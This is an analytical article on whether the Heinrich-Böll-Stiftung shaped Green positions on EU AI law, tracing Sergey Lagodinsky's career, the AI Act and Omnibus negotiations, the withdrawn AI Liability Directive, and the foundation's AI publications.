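# Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung alumni and Green AI legislation: Sergey Lagodinsky and the foundation's influence in the European Parliament

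## The foundation, the Green group and the people who moved between them

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is the political foundation affiliated with Germany's Green party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen. It is based in Berlin, is named after the novelist Heinrich Böll, and took its present form in 1997, when three predecessors merged. Sergey Lagodinsky, a lawyer, ran its department for the European Union and North America until June 2019. He then entered the European Parliament as a member of Greens/EFA, a group of Green, regionalist and some other parties. He became one of the group's two negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

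A party-affiliated foundation could have shaped a party's AI law through its people or its ideas. A former employee brings the foundation's influence to parliament only if they learned something there that is relevant to the bill, so the dates and duties of their jobs matter more than the fact that they moved. Ideas can spread without anyone changing jobs, and tracing them requires comparing texts.

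### What a German political foundation is

Germany's larger parties each have an affiliated foundation that provides political education at home and abroad, holds events, conducts research and awards scholarships, according to DW's *German far-right foundation to get state funding* (2023). The state provides most of the foundations' funding. Federal funding for them came to about €660 million in 2019, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023). About €130 million of that was general grants for political education, which a foundation can use across its whole programme. Other federal grants are for specific purposes. *Status und Finanzierung von parteinahen Stiftungen* (2006), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), listed the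 development ministry as the funder of foreign offices and partner projects, and the education ministry as the funder of scholarships within Germany.

The legal separation between foundation and party stems from this funding. On 14 July 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not give parties money for political education. It may fund only institutions that are legally and practically independent of the parties and that do the work on their own responsibility and with an open mind. According to a summary of the judgment by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a foundation may not produce material that a party could use in a campaign, lend its staff to help with campaigning, or run polls to provide information a party needs before an election. The judges accepted that a party would still get some benefit from its foundation's work.

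Five foundations, including the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, adopted rules based on the principle in a joint declaration in November 1998. The rules bar a foundation's chair, managing board member and treasurer from holding a comparable post in the party. In 2006, neither of the two full-time members of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's board held party office, and one of the nine members of its supervisory board sat in the Bundestag. *Staatliche Alimentierung parteinaher Stiftungen* (Hug, 2017) described the foundations' position as a constant conflict between closeness to the party and distance from it.

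The Federal Constitutional Court returned to the subject after the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland complained that the Bundestag had left its foundation out of the 2019 budget. On 22 February 2023 the judges held that the Bundestag could not award the general grants through the annual budget alone and had to pass a separate act. They first had to decide whether funding a foundation helps its party, and their reasoning on that point bears directly on Lagodinsky's case. They found a "special closeness" between a party and its foundation, based on the party's recognition of the foundation, overlapping personnel and shared convictions. Foundations pass their research to the parties, which can then consider longer-term developments when they decide day-to-day questions. Scholarship programmes help the parties recruit. But experts at the hearing told the judges that it is virtually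 impossible to identify a direct causal link between a foundation's work and its party's competitive position.

Germany's highest court regards it as normal for people and research to move from foundation to party. Any single move is therefore weak evidence that the foundation influenced a particular law. One would expect to find former foundation staff in Green politics even if the foundation had no influence on Green AI policy.

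Germany had no act on funding political foundations until the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* of 19 December 2023 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023). Its wording on independence is almost identical to the 1986 formula. A party may recognise only one foundation, and section 9 names the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung for the Greens. Each eligible foundation gets a base of 1 per cent of the general grants, and the rest is split according to the affiliated parties' average results in the last four Bundestag elections. The Green party therefore may not direct the foundation, but the foundation's income rises and falls with the Green vote, after a lag.

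The act also requires foundations to publish an annual report that names the members of their governing bodies and any donor of more than €10,000 in a year. Because it does not require them to report what former employees and scholarship holders went on to do, anyone who wants to count a foundation's alumni in a parliament has to work through individual biographies.

### How the Parliament made the AI Act

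The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then had to agree on one text. Two parliamentary committees jointly led the work, LIBE for civil liberties and IMCO for the internal market. Each appointed a rapporteur to write the draft and lead the negotiation. IMCO chose the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, and LIBE chose the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. The other political groups named shadow rapporteurs to bargain with the rapporteurs on their behalf. Lagodinsky was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur in LIBE, and the group had another in IMCO. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and reached a deal that December in the trilogue, its negotiation with the Council and the Commission on the final text. The law, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices,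 such as social scoring, and allows the police to use real-time remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their face or other bodily traits) in public places only under narrow exceptions. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are subject to duties that include risk management and human oversight. Chatbot providers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, and most other systems are subject to few duties or none. General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, have their own rules, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some of these duties.

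Lagodinsky was a shadow rapporteur from a group with about a tenth of the seats, so he could not write the AI Act himself. Any ideas he brought with him had to pass through his own group, then through compromises with larger groups, then through the Council. The foundation could therefore have influenced the Green position while having hardly any influence on the Act.

### Lagodinsky before the Parliament

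Lagodinsky directed the foundation's department from 2012 until he entered the Parliament in 2019, according to *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a biography by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The biography also includes Turkey in the department's remit. He had studied law in Göttingen and public administration at Harvard. In September 2003 he became programme director at the Berlin office of the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation, and he advised it from 2006 to the end of 2008. He then held fellowships at a Berlin think tank and at Yale before working for about a year as an attorney with the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe.

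The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile from after his election, lists his specialist fields as transatlantic relations, international and constitutional law, and the "law and politics of diversity and integration". The foundation's older profile of the same title, from his years in the post, lists transatlantic relations, global security and international law. Neither list includes AI, data protection or any other part of digital policy. His 2014 book, *Contexts of Antisemitism*, is about antisemitism and freedom of expression in German and international law.

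Lagodinsky is an alumnus of the foundation in the sense that it employed him. Whether he also held one of its scholarships is unconfirmed. The later profile lists his fellowships at the New Responsibility Foundation and at Yale, but no scholarship from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung.

The dates make it hard to support a strong claim that the foundation shaped the AI Act through Lagodinsky. He left the foundation about 22 months before the Commission proposed the Act. Even the Commission's white paper on AI, which sketched the approach, appeared after he left, in February 2020. The foundation could not have briefed him on the bill while he worked there, because it did not yet exist.

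Digital policy does not seem to have been his department's responsibility either. The organisation chart of July 2026 shows a Digital Policy Division separate from the European Union and North America Division (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, 2026), though the structure may have been different in 2019. The same chart also provides the best argument for the foundation's influence, because it makes the European Union and North America Division responsible for the offices in Brussels and Washington. If that was so in Lagodinsky's time, he supervised the colleagues who worked closest to the European Parliament and would have arrived there with contacts that most new members lack. These contacts could have made him more receptive to the foundation's later work on AI, but they would not have given him a position on face recognition.

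Lagodinsky's legal outlook, which emphasizes constitutional rights and minorities, plausibly prepared him to treat AI as a question of rights. That outlook is hard to credit to the foundation, since he had trained as a lawyer and spent years at the American Jewish Committee before the foundation hired him. He is now a vice-president of Greens/EFA, responsible for foreign affairs and digital policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sergey Lagodinsky*. The foreign affairs role continues his work at the foundation, but nothing in the foundation's descriptions of him corresponds to the digital role.

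### Moves in other directions

Vérane Meyer's job at the foundation did concern digital technology. She ran its digital policy division from January 2020 until January 2024, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Vérane Meyer*, and had earlier worked on education and labour-market policy at Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. She took up the post half a year after Lagodinsky left his. Her four years in it covered nearly all of the bill's development, from just before the white paper to just after the trilogue deal.

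In February 2024 Meyer moved to the federal environment ministry, then headed by the Green politician Steffi Lemke, to work on sustainable AI, according to a biographical note by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung in Baden-Württemberg. Of all the moves on record, this one comes closest to a channel from the foundation to Green politics on AI itself. However, it took Meyer to a national ministry rather than the Parliament, and it came two months after negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act. Anything Meyer's division gave to Greens/EFA during the negotiations must have reached the group through papers, events or conversations.

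Jan Philipp Albrecht went the opposite way, from the European Parliament to the foundation. He was a Green member of the Parliament from 2009 to 2018 and its rapporteur for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. He became a minister in the state of Schleswig-Holstein in September 2018, with digitalisation among his responsibilities, and co-president of the foundation in June 2022, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Jan Philipp Albrecht*. The foundation announced in *New Foundation Presidents as of April 2022* (2021) that its members' assembly had elected him together with Imme Scholz. The assembly re-elected both on 27 November 2026, according to the foundation's *Imme Scholz und Jan Philipp Albrecht als Vorstand wiedergewählt* (2026).

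Albrecht's move to the foundation makes it harder to infer the foundation's influence from similarities between its papers and Green amendments. He became its president a year before the Parliament voted on its AI position, and he had already done nine years of Green parliamentary work on police powers, privacy and issues described in the foundation's profile as "civil rights in the digital age". If a foundation paper from 2023 resembles a Green amendment from the same year, the foundation may have influenced the group, but the resemblance could just as well come from the Green digital policy that Albrecht helped to make long before either was written.

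The presidents have since given both AI and Brussels more prominence in describing the foundation's work. In their foreword to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), Scholz and Albrecht list the rapid development of AI among the challenges that will shape society for a long time, and they want to equip the whole foundation to deal better with EU policy. After his re-election, Albrecht called the foundation a "Think- und Do-Tank" of Green politics and named digitalisation for the common good among its aims. These statements from 2026 are weak evidence of how much capacity the foundation had for AI policy when the Parliament was drafting its amendments. If anything, the wish to become stronger on EU policy suggests that its leaders had thought it too weak in that area.

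Rebecca Lenhard holds roles in the Green parliamentary group and the foundation at the same time, rather than having moved from one to the other. She is a computer scientist and former IT consultant who entered the Bundestag in 2025 and covers AI and digital sovereignty for the group. Since May 2025 she has also co-chaired the foundation's Economic Circle on Digital Regulatory Policy, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Europe Must Have the Courage to Set Its Own Digital Standards*, an interview with her. Advice can therefore pass in both directions without anyone changing employer. Her foundation role began nine months after the AI Act came into force, and members of the Bundestag do not vote on EU legislation. Any effect the circle had on European AI law would therefore have to be on later changes, such as the Digital Omnibus, and through German federal politics.

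There is a similar case among Germany's Christian Democrats. Kai Zenner was a research associate at the Brussels office of their affiliated foundation, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, before he became head of office for the Christian Democrat member Axel Voss in 2017, according to ITIF's *Kai Zenner*. Voss was shadow rapporteur on the AI Act in LIBE for the centre-right European People's Party, the same role that Lagodinsky had for Greens/EFA. Zenner took part in the negotiations "on a technical level", according to Tech Policy Press' *Kai Zenner*, and his slide deck *The AI Act and the EU’s digital competitiveness* lists the Act among his key files. Two German shadow rapporteurs on the same committee therefore had ties to a party foundation, Lagodinsky through his own career and Voss through his chief adviser's.

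Zenner, too, had left his foundation about four years before the Commission proposed the Act. The parallel suggests that German foundations are a common stage in Brussels political careers, including those of people who later take quite different views of AI regulation. Zenner's path is easy to follow because he writes and speaks in public under his own name. Most parliamentary assistants do not, so a search for alumni is likely to miss some of them. A former scholarship holder who drafted amendments in a Green office could have influenced the text more than Lagodinsky's old post did, without leaving a public biography.

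## Sergey Lagodinsky's work on AI law

### The AI Act

Lagodinsky negotiated the AI Act alongside Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who was the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. In the group's statements on the two main votes, he spoke about policing and fundamental rights, while she spoke about chatbots, technology companies and energy use. The group wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public places and binding rules for general-purpose AI models. It also wanted organisations to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and developers to report AI's environmental costs. It gained something on all four points, but the final text of March 2024 was narrower on each than the Parliament's position of June 2023.

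The group lost most on biometric identification. It had long campaigned against facial recognition, arguing that the technology wrongly flags many innocent people and discriminates against under-represented groups, according to Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited the police from identifying people in public in real time, with exceptions for finding missing children, preventing attacks and tracing suspects. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to remove those exceptions and to ban identification from recorded footage unless a judge approved it in connection with a specific serious crime.

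The Council wanted the exceptions back and largely got them. Article 5 of the Act allows the police to use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases the police can start before getting approval. Identification from recorded footage became a high-risk use instead of a banned one. The result is closer to the Commission's proposal than to the ban the Parliament had voted for. On the day of the final vote, Lagodinsky said in a Greens/EFA press release that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", though he considered them a substantial improvement on the proposal.

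The other bans also became narrower. In June 2023 Lagodinsky welcomed bans on predictive policing and on systems that recognise emotions, gender or sexual orientation. In March 2024 he welcomed bans on emotion surveillance "of students and employees" and on "certain instances" of predictive policing and categorisation. This narrower wording accurately described the final law. The Parliament had wanted to stop police and border authorities from using emotion recognition, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education. Predictive policing is banned only when it predicts that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

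Lagodinsky also said in June 2023 that the Commission had proposed none of these bans. That was true of the bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing, but the Parliament's ban on biometric identification widened one that the Commission had proposed.

The fundamental-rights impact assessment was new, and Lagodinsky mentioned it after both votes. The Parliament's version required it of organisations using almost any high-risk system. Article 27 of the final Act limits the requirement to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to check creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses software to rank job applicants therefore does not have to do the assessment, even though the system is high-risk.

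The Commission's proposal, published a year and a half before ChatGPT, did not address general-purpose models. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to make the developers of all such models identify and reduce risks, check their training data and register the models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for voluntary codes instead, although the Greens were then part of the German government. The final Act kept binding rules. All developers have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models, but only the developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Van Sparrentak said that the largest models would "have to be fully tested before entering the EU". However, the developers run these tests themselves and do not need an authority's approval before release.

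The Parliament had voted to require high-risk systems to record their energy use and developers of general-purpose models to reduce their models' energy use. Under the final Act, these developers must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. For high-risk systems, the Commission must ask standards bodies for methods of reporting and reducing the use of energy and other resources. This requirement is much weaker than the Parliament's, but it still goes beyond the original proposal, which left environmental matters to voluntary codes.

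Greens/EFA took credit for many of these gains in both press releases, though it needed larger groups to agree to every one of them.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets obligations for companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to make compensation claims easier. Lagodinsky became the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur on the directive in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI).

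Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused them damage. Suppose an employer's software ranks a job applicant last because of her ethnic origin. The evidence of a fault is in the company's technical files, which she cannot see. Even with the files, she may be unable to show how the fault led to her ranking. The Commission saw this need to prove causality as a gap in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

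The directive would have helped claimants by forcing companies to disclose technical documents and by easing the burden of proof (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once the applicant had established a fault, and shown that it had probably influenced the ranking and that the ranking had harmed her, the court could have presumed that the fault led to the ranking. The company could have rebutted both presumptions. The directive would not have made companies liable for every harm their systems caused, because claimants would still have had to establish a fault.

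Opponents thought the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, made the AI Liability Directive unnecessary. The revised law covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It would not help the job applicant, though, because it deals with injury, property damage and lost data rather than discrimination, and because she would want to sue the employer as well as the manufacturer. Axel Voss, the Christian Democrat who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, was concerned about overlaps between the two laws but saw enough "loopholes" to go ahead, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

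The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* put the decision in the context of the 2024 US election and pressure from large technology companies, but added that the directive's prospects had always been in doubt. American pressure may have affected the timing, but Bird & Bird described a general lack of interest among EU governments from the start, long before the election.

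Lagodinsky argued against the withdrawal that April in a magazine article, *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025). He wrote that he fully shared the aim of cutting red tape but increasingly doubted the Commission's means, and warned that its "so-called simplification" would harm both competitiveness and consumers. The harm to consumers is easy to see, since claimants would lose the help with evidence and proof. The harm to competitiveness is more debatable, because it depends on whether companies would gain more from similar rules across the EU, as the Commission had argued in 2022, than they would lose from more successful claims.

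Much of the Parliament disagreed with him. On 20 May 2025 IMCO voted 32 to 15 to reject the directive as premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

### The legal affairs committee's opinion on the Digital Omnibus

Lagodinsky's work on the AI Act continued after the 2024 election. He represents JURI in the Parliament's working group on the Act's implementation and enforcement. The group can question the Commission but cannot change the law. He also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits on what AI may do.

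The Commission reopened the Act on 19 November 2025 by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it did this because member states had been slow to designate supervisory authorities and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Van Sparrentak negotiated for Lagodinsky's group in IMCO, and Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirate Party in LIBE. Lagodinsky, no longer one of the group's negotiators, was rapporteur for JURI's opinion, a list of amendments that the two lead committees could adopt or ignore.

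He presented a draft on 2 February 2026, and JURI adopted the opinion on 24 February by 18 votes to 6. Both Greens present voted in favour, as did the centre-right, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Left. The two larger groups to the right of the centre-right cast the six votes against. The European Parliament (2026) printed the full opinion in its report on the Omnibus.

Several of the 59 amendments would have strengthened protection:

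- They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- They kept a duty, which the Commission wanted to abolish, to register systems that fall into a high-risk area but that the provider considers harmless.
- They allowed companies to process sensitive personal data to correct bias only where "strictly necessary".
- They gave authorities that protect fundamental rights direct access to technical documentation.

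Other amendments would have loosened the Act. One excluded systems that companies use only within their own corporate group, as long as these have no impact on individuals. Another gave businesses with fewer than ten employees two more years to comply with the high-risk rules. A third allowed a system to escape the high-risk category if its provider ensured "meaningful human intervention or review". This last change could have opened a large gap, because human oversight is already one of the duties for high-risk systems, and a provider could have used it to avoid the others.

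The opinion also contradicts itself. One amendment states that the Omnibus creates no new legal categories of AI system, while another calls AI agents, which carry out actions with little supervision, "a new category" of application. A third rules out any change to the Act's scope, classification or deadlines, although other amendments change all three. These contradictions suggest that the committee assembled the text from different members' proposals, so the opinion is poor evidence of what Lagodinsky wanted.

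His draft is better evidence, at least on agents. It would have expanded the Act's definition of an AI system to cover decisions or actions that influence a physical or virtual environment, according to DDG's *AI Act* (2026), a summary by a French law firm. The adopted opinion leaves that definition unchanged and only explains in a recital, part of a law's non-binding introduction, that agents already fall within it. The draft also contained the ban on sexual deepfakes, which was kept.

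Lagodinsky had to declare which lobbyists' input he had included in the opinion. He named 15 organisations, among them Volkswagen, Philips, Adobe, OpenAI and the digital industry association Bitkom. Only two, the consumer federation vzbv and the Mozilla Foundation, do not mainly represent business. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is not on the list, but this is only modest evidence against direct input from the foundation on this file, since such a declaration would not capture what Lagodinsky had learned from it over the years.

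### From the opinion to the law of June 2026

The law that the Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 resembles the JURI opinion in several places. It bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The lead committees justified the ban on sexual images in almost the same words as JURI, including the phrase "urgent need for explicit regulatory prohibition". They voted three weeks after JURI and may have copied its text, or both may have used a common draft. The ban had wide support after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, so it would probably have passed without the opinion.

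JURI had also asked for fixed deadlines. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date in case this took too long. JURI deleted the link to the Commission's confirmation and kept the final dates. The law also uses fixed dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but they also mean the public won't be protected earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

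JURI got less of what it wanted on the marking of AI-generated content. The Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems until 2 February 2027 to make their output detectable as artificial. JURI wanted no extension beyond August 2026, but the final deadline is 2 December 2026.

The opinion favoured industry on machinery, moving it to the part of the Act under which product-safety law, rather than the Act itself, sets most of the requirements. The final law also removes overlapping rules for machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Exemptions for industry nearly prevented a deal. When talks stalled in late April, van Sparrentak accused the centre-right of endangering AI safety for the sake of "a handful of German companies", according to Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026). Two months earlier, Lagodinsky had voted for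 an opinion that contained one such exemption, though he may have accepted it to secure a majority.

Greens/EFA mostly supported the Omnibus, although the group objected to having one at all. In the lead committees, eight of its members voted for the Parliament's negotiating position and one against. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that, in the debate on the final deal, Greens/EFA and the Left both argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act. The two groups then voted differently. Among the Greens, 35 voted for the law, 2 voted against and 9 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, while 31 of the 41 Left members who took part voted against. The law passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

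Van Sparrentak explained the Greens' support in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026). She called the outcome "a Green win especially for women and children" and said the group had kept deregulation to a minimum. In *AI Omnibus deal*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, had urged the Parliament to reject the deal. Most of the group accepted a compromise that its allies outside the Parliament opposed. The Council adopted the law on 29 June.

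Lagodinsky also works on foreign affairs. The European Parliament lists him as chair of its delegation to the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, a forum with parliaments from the EU's eastern neighbours. The Greens/EFA group elected him as one of its vice-presidents on 25 June 2024 (Greens/EFA, 2024). The group elected new leaders on 14 October 2026, and whether he kept the post is unconfirmed.

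## What the foundation published on AI, and the case that it fed Green positions

The foundation published on AI throughout the years the Parliament worked on the AI Act. Outside writers produced most of this work, as interviews, short commentaries and event reports. Many criticised the Act for the same reasons as the Greens, but some were wary of the bans the Greens wanted.

### Before the Parliament's vote

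In March 2019, three months before Lagodinsky left, the foundation published two articles on digital regulation that its Washington office still lists in the foundation's *Digitalization* collection. Malte Spitz argued that societies could learn from environmental policy how to shape digital life, with clear rules, incentives for innovation and empowered citizens. Ellen Ueberschär praised the General Data Protection Regulation as a Green political success. If Lagodinsky's department oversaw the Washington office at the time, these articles are the closest known link between his old job and digital policy. However, neither was mainly about AI, and Ueberschär was praising a law that Greens in the Parliament had already helped to pass.

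On 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the foundation published *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center* (Chen, 2021), an interview with Sarah Chander, who led EDRi's work on AI and discrimination. Asked about loopholes in the draft, Chander said that it banned facial recognition in wording only. It had an exception for counter-terrorism, where she feared Muslims would be profiled, and another for a list of serious crimes so long that it included "swindling". She wanted the EU to ban predictive policing altogether, arguing that such systems operate amid racial and class inequality, so no correction to the data could stop them from discriminating.

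Chander also objected that the draft let developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, and that it did not class some systems that claim to recognise race, disability or gender identity as high-risk. More broadly, she complained that the Commission had regulated dealings between AI companies and their customers but neglected the people the systems are used to assess. She found that the draft did not set out what rights someone would have if an AI system wrongly profiled them.

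The pieces that followed that winter were more cautious. Christian Djeffal's background paper for the foundation's Tel Aviv office, *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2021), set out the arguments on both sides. He thought prohibitions "hard to define" but considered legislation the best place to define them. Venkina interviewed Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, for *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Washington office supported. Newman pointed out that the bill left most uses of AI unregulated and said it was "not an extreme regulatory proposal". In January 2022 the Hong Kong office published *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article by Alexandre Erler, a philosopher in Taipei, on which uses the EU should prohibit. Erler argued that for the most worrying uses the line between regulation and prohibition can be "a tricky one to draw".

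The Hong Kong office then organised a larger project on AI regulation. In May and June 2022 it held three webinars with the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU), on risk-based regulation, explainable AI and data rights. Six of the nine speakers were academics and one worked for Tata Consultancy Services, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Regulating AI*. The other two were Chander and Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament. Zora Siebert, who ran the digital policy programme at the foundation's Brussels office, moderated Geese's session. There, the computer scientist Toby Walsh compared AI to electricity, which is in too many devices to regulate in one generic way. Geese replied that people should be the ones to "switch the lights on and off", according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Heinrich Böll Stiftung and APRU Discuss Risk-based Governance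 of AI*.

Kal Joffres, who had moderated the webinar on explainable AI, wrote *Regulating AI*, a synthesis of the series that the organisers released in early 2023. He advised lawmakers to be careful "about prohibiting entire classes of applications a priori" (Joffres, 2023), because a system's risk depends on where and how people use it. He gave the example of software that decides which patients get a medical appointment first. It might pose little risk in Denmark, where everyone has the same kind of health insurance. In Germany, privately insured patients tend to get appointments sooner, so software trained on German data could learn to put them ahead of patients with a greater medical need. Joffres called regulating AI in advance without regard to context "a blunt instrument", and wanted governments to put more weight on transparency and on monitoring systems already in use.

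### After the trilogue deal

Much of the foundation's work on AI's environmental harms appeared after December 2023, when negotiators had agreed on the Act. On 15 February 2024 the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published a report by Jaana Müller-Brehm and Merlin Münch on a conference about large AI models. Its title asked whether AI was getting ever bigger instead of greener. Vérane Meyer, the head of the digital policy division, had left weeks earlier.

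José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira gave a fuller account that spring, after the Parliament's final vote, in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*. He called the Act a "missed opportunity" and showed how the trilogue had weakened the Parliament's environmental rules. One of them would have extended the fundamental-rights impact assessment to foreseeable environmental harm. He noted that the remaining duty to document energy consumption leaves out water, minerals and electronic waste. He also doubted that standards bodies would do much to reduce resource use, since many of their members come from companies that would bear the cost.

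In October 2024, two months after the Act came into force, the foundation's feminist Gunda Werner Institute published an article by Lena Rohrbach in its *Artificial Intelligence* collection. She criticised the exemptions that the Act gives security authorities for high-risk technologies, and argued that it protects refugees even less than people who do not have to flee. Erik Marquardt, a Green member of the Parliament, had the same concern. His article *The world's first AI law*, written after the trilogue deal, is about why the law must protect refugees in particular. It is undated, so it is impossible to tell which of them wrote first.

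None of these later pieces could have shaped the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, but they show that foundation authors and Green politicians had similar concerns. They could also have influenced how the Greens approached the Act's enforcement or its revision in 2026.

### Did the Greens take up these ideas?

The case for influence begins with policing, where the objections Chander raised in her interview to the facial-recognition exceptions and to predictive policing match what the Greens backed in the Parliament two years later. The Green European Journal published the interview, *Automating Bias?* (Chen and Chander, 2021), three weeks after the original, with a credit to the foundation. It also carried an Albanian version of Erler's article, *Rregullimi ose Ndalimi?* (Erler, 2022). Foundation material thus had a documented route into Green circles, although no record shows that Lagodinsky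 or his staff read it.

On facial recognition, however, the Greens had taken a position before the interview. Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), issued on the day of the Commission's proposal, criticised the Commission for continuing to allow automatic facial recognition in public places. Chander could still have given the Greens useful arguments on other points, such as why better data would not make predictive policing fair. But those arguments came from EDRi, which was campaigning on the Act, so the Greens could have heard them without the foundation.

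The timing is more favourable to the foundation on environmental costs. In December 2021 Djeffal wrote that the debate rarely mentioned the energy costs of AI. On 26 April 2022 the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published a commentary by Laranjeira de Pereira and Thiago Guimarães Moraes on AI's effects on workers and the environment. They asked how bills in Europe and Brazil dealt with these effects, beyond the familiar issues of surveillance and bias. The Parliament voted for environmental duties almost fourteen months later, so Green negotiators had plenty of time to use the commentary.

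Still, a Green group would probably ask how much energy a technology uses without a foundation's prompting. The foundation's Berlin office republished the commentary on 17 May 2023, but that was only four weeks before the Parliament's vote, which is late to introduce a new idea. Laranjeira de Pereira's 2024 article also does little to support the case. He went through the Parliament's environmental amendments one by one without naming who had proposed them or suggesting that his earlier work had played any part. If he knew that his commentary had led to an amendment, he might well have mentioned it, although modesty could also explain why he didn't.

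If the overlap with Chander counts as evidence of influence, the differences between Joffres and the Greens count against it. His report came out a few months before the Parliament's vote, when the Greens could still have acted on it. He wrote that facial recognition has both beneficial and harmful uses, and he did not object when he mentioned the exception for missing children, which the Greens wanted to abolish. Following the Commission's categories, he also listed emotion recognition among the systems with little or no risk. He saw transparency as the remedy for its unreliable results, whereas Lagodinsky welcomed a ban on the technology a few months later.

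Joffres was summarising a discussion, however, and the organisers stated that his report did not represent a consensus or necessarily their own views. Djeffal's paper and Laranjeira de Pereira's 2024 article have similar disclaimers. Publishing a range of views is consistent with the foundation's legal duty to work independently of its party. But these texts do not amount to a foundation position on biometric bans that the Greens could have adopted. Because the foundation published such varied authors, a reader who looks only for similarities to Green positions will find some whether or not it had any influence.

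Parts of Joffres's report do resemble Green policy. He wrote that technical fixes often cannot remove bias, for instance from policing data, and that impact assessments should consider everyone affected by a system, not only its users. But he described the fundamental-rights impact assessment as already in the bill. The Commission's proposal did not contain it, so he was probably referring to amendments under discussion in the Parliament. He therefore seems to have taken this idea from the Parliament.

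### Contacts between the foundation and Green legislators

When it announced the webinars, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung described itself as "networked to relevant actors", including members of parliament and others involved in the EU's AI law. This is the most direct evidence of a channel to legislators during the negotiations, and it dates from when the Parliament was working on its amendments. But organisers have an incentive to advertise their connections, and the foundation did not name these members or claim to have advised them.

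Geese was certainly one of them. At the time of the webinar, she coordinated the Green members of the Parliament's special committee on AI in the digital age. Lagodinsky's co-negotiator, van Sparrentak, had also served on that committee, so anything Geese learned from the foundation could easily have reached a negotiator. The foundation also hosted her for a discussion of online violence with the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and invited her to a conversation with the journalist Karen Hao in April 2026, according to the foundation's *Empire of AI*.

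These events show a lasting relationship, but Geese spoke at each of them to give her own views. The Hong Kong office had designed its webinars to bring together people from Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, where several governments were working on their own AI rules, and Geese's role was to present a European legislator's perspective. She may have learned something from the other speakers, but an hour-long public webinar is a poor setting for working out amendments.

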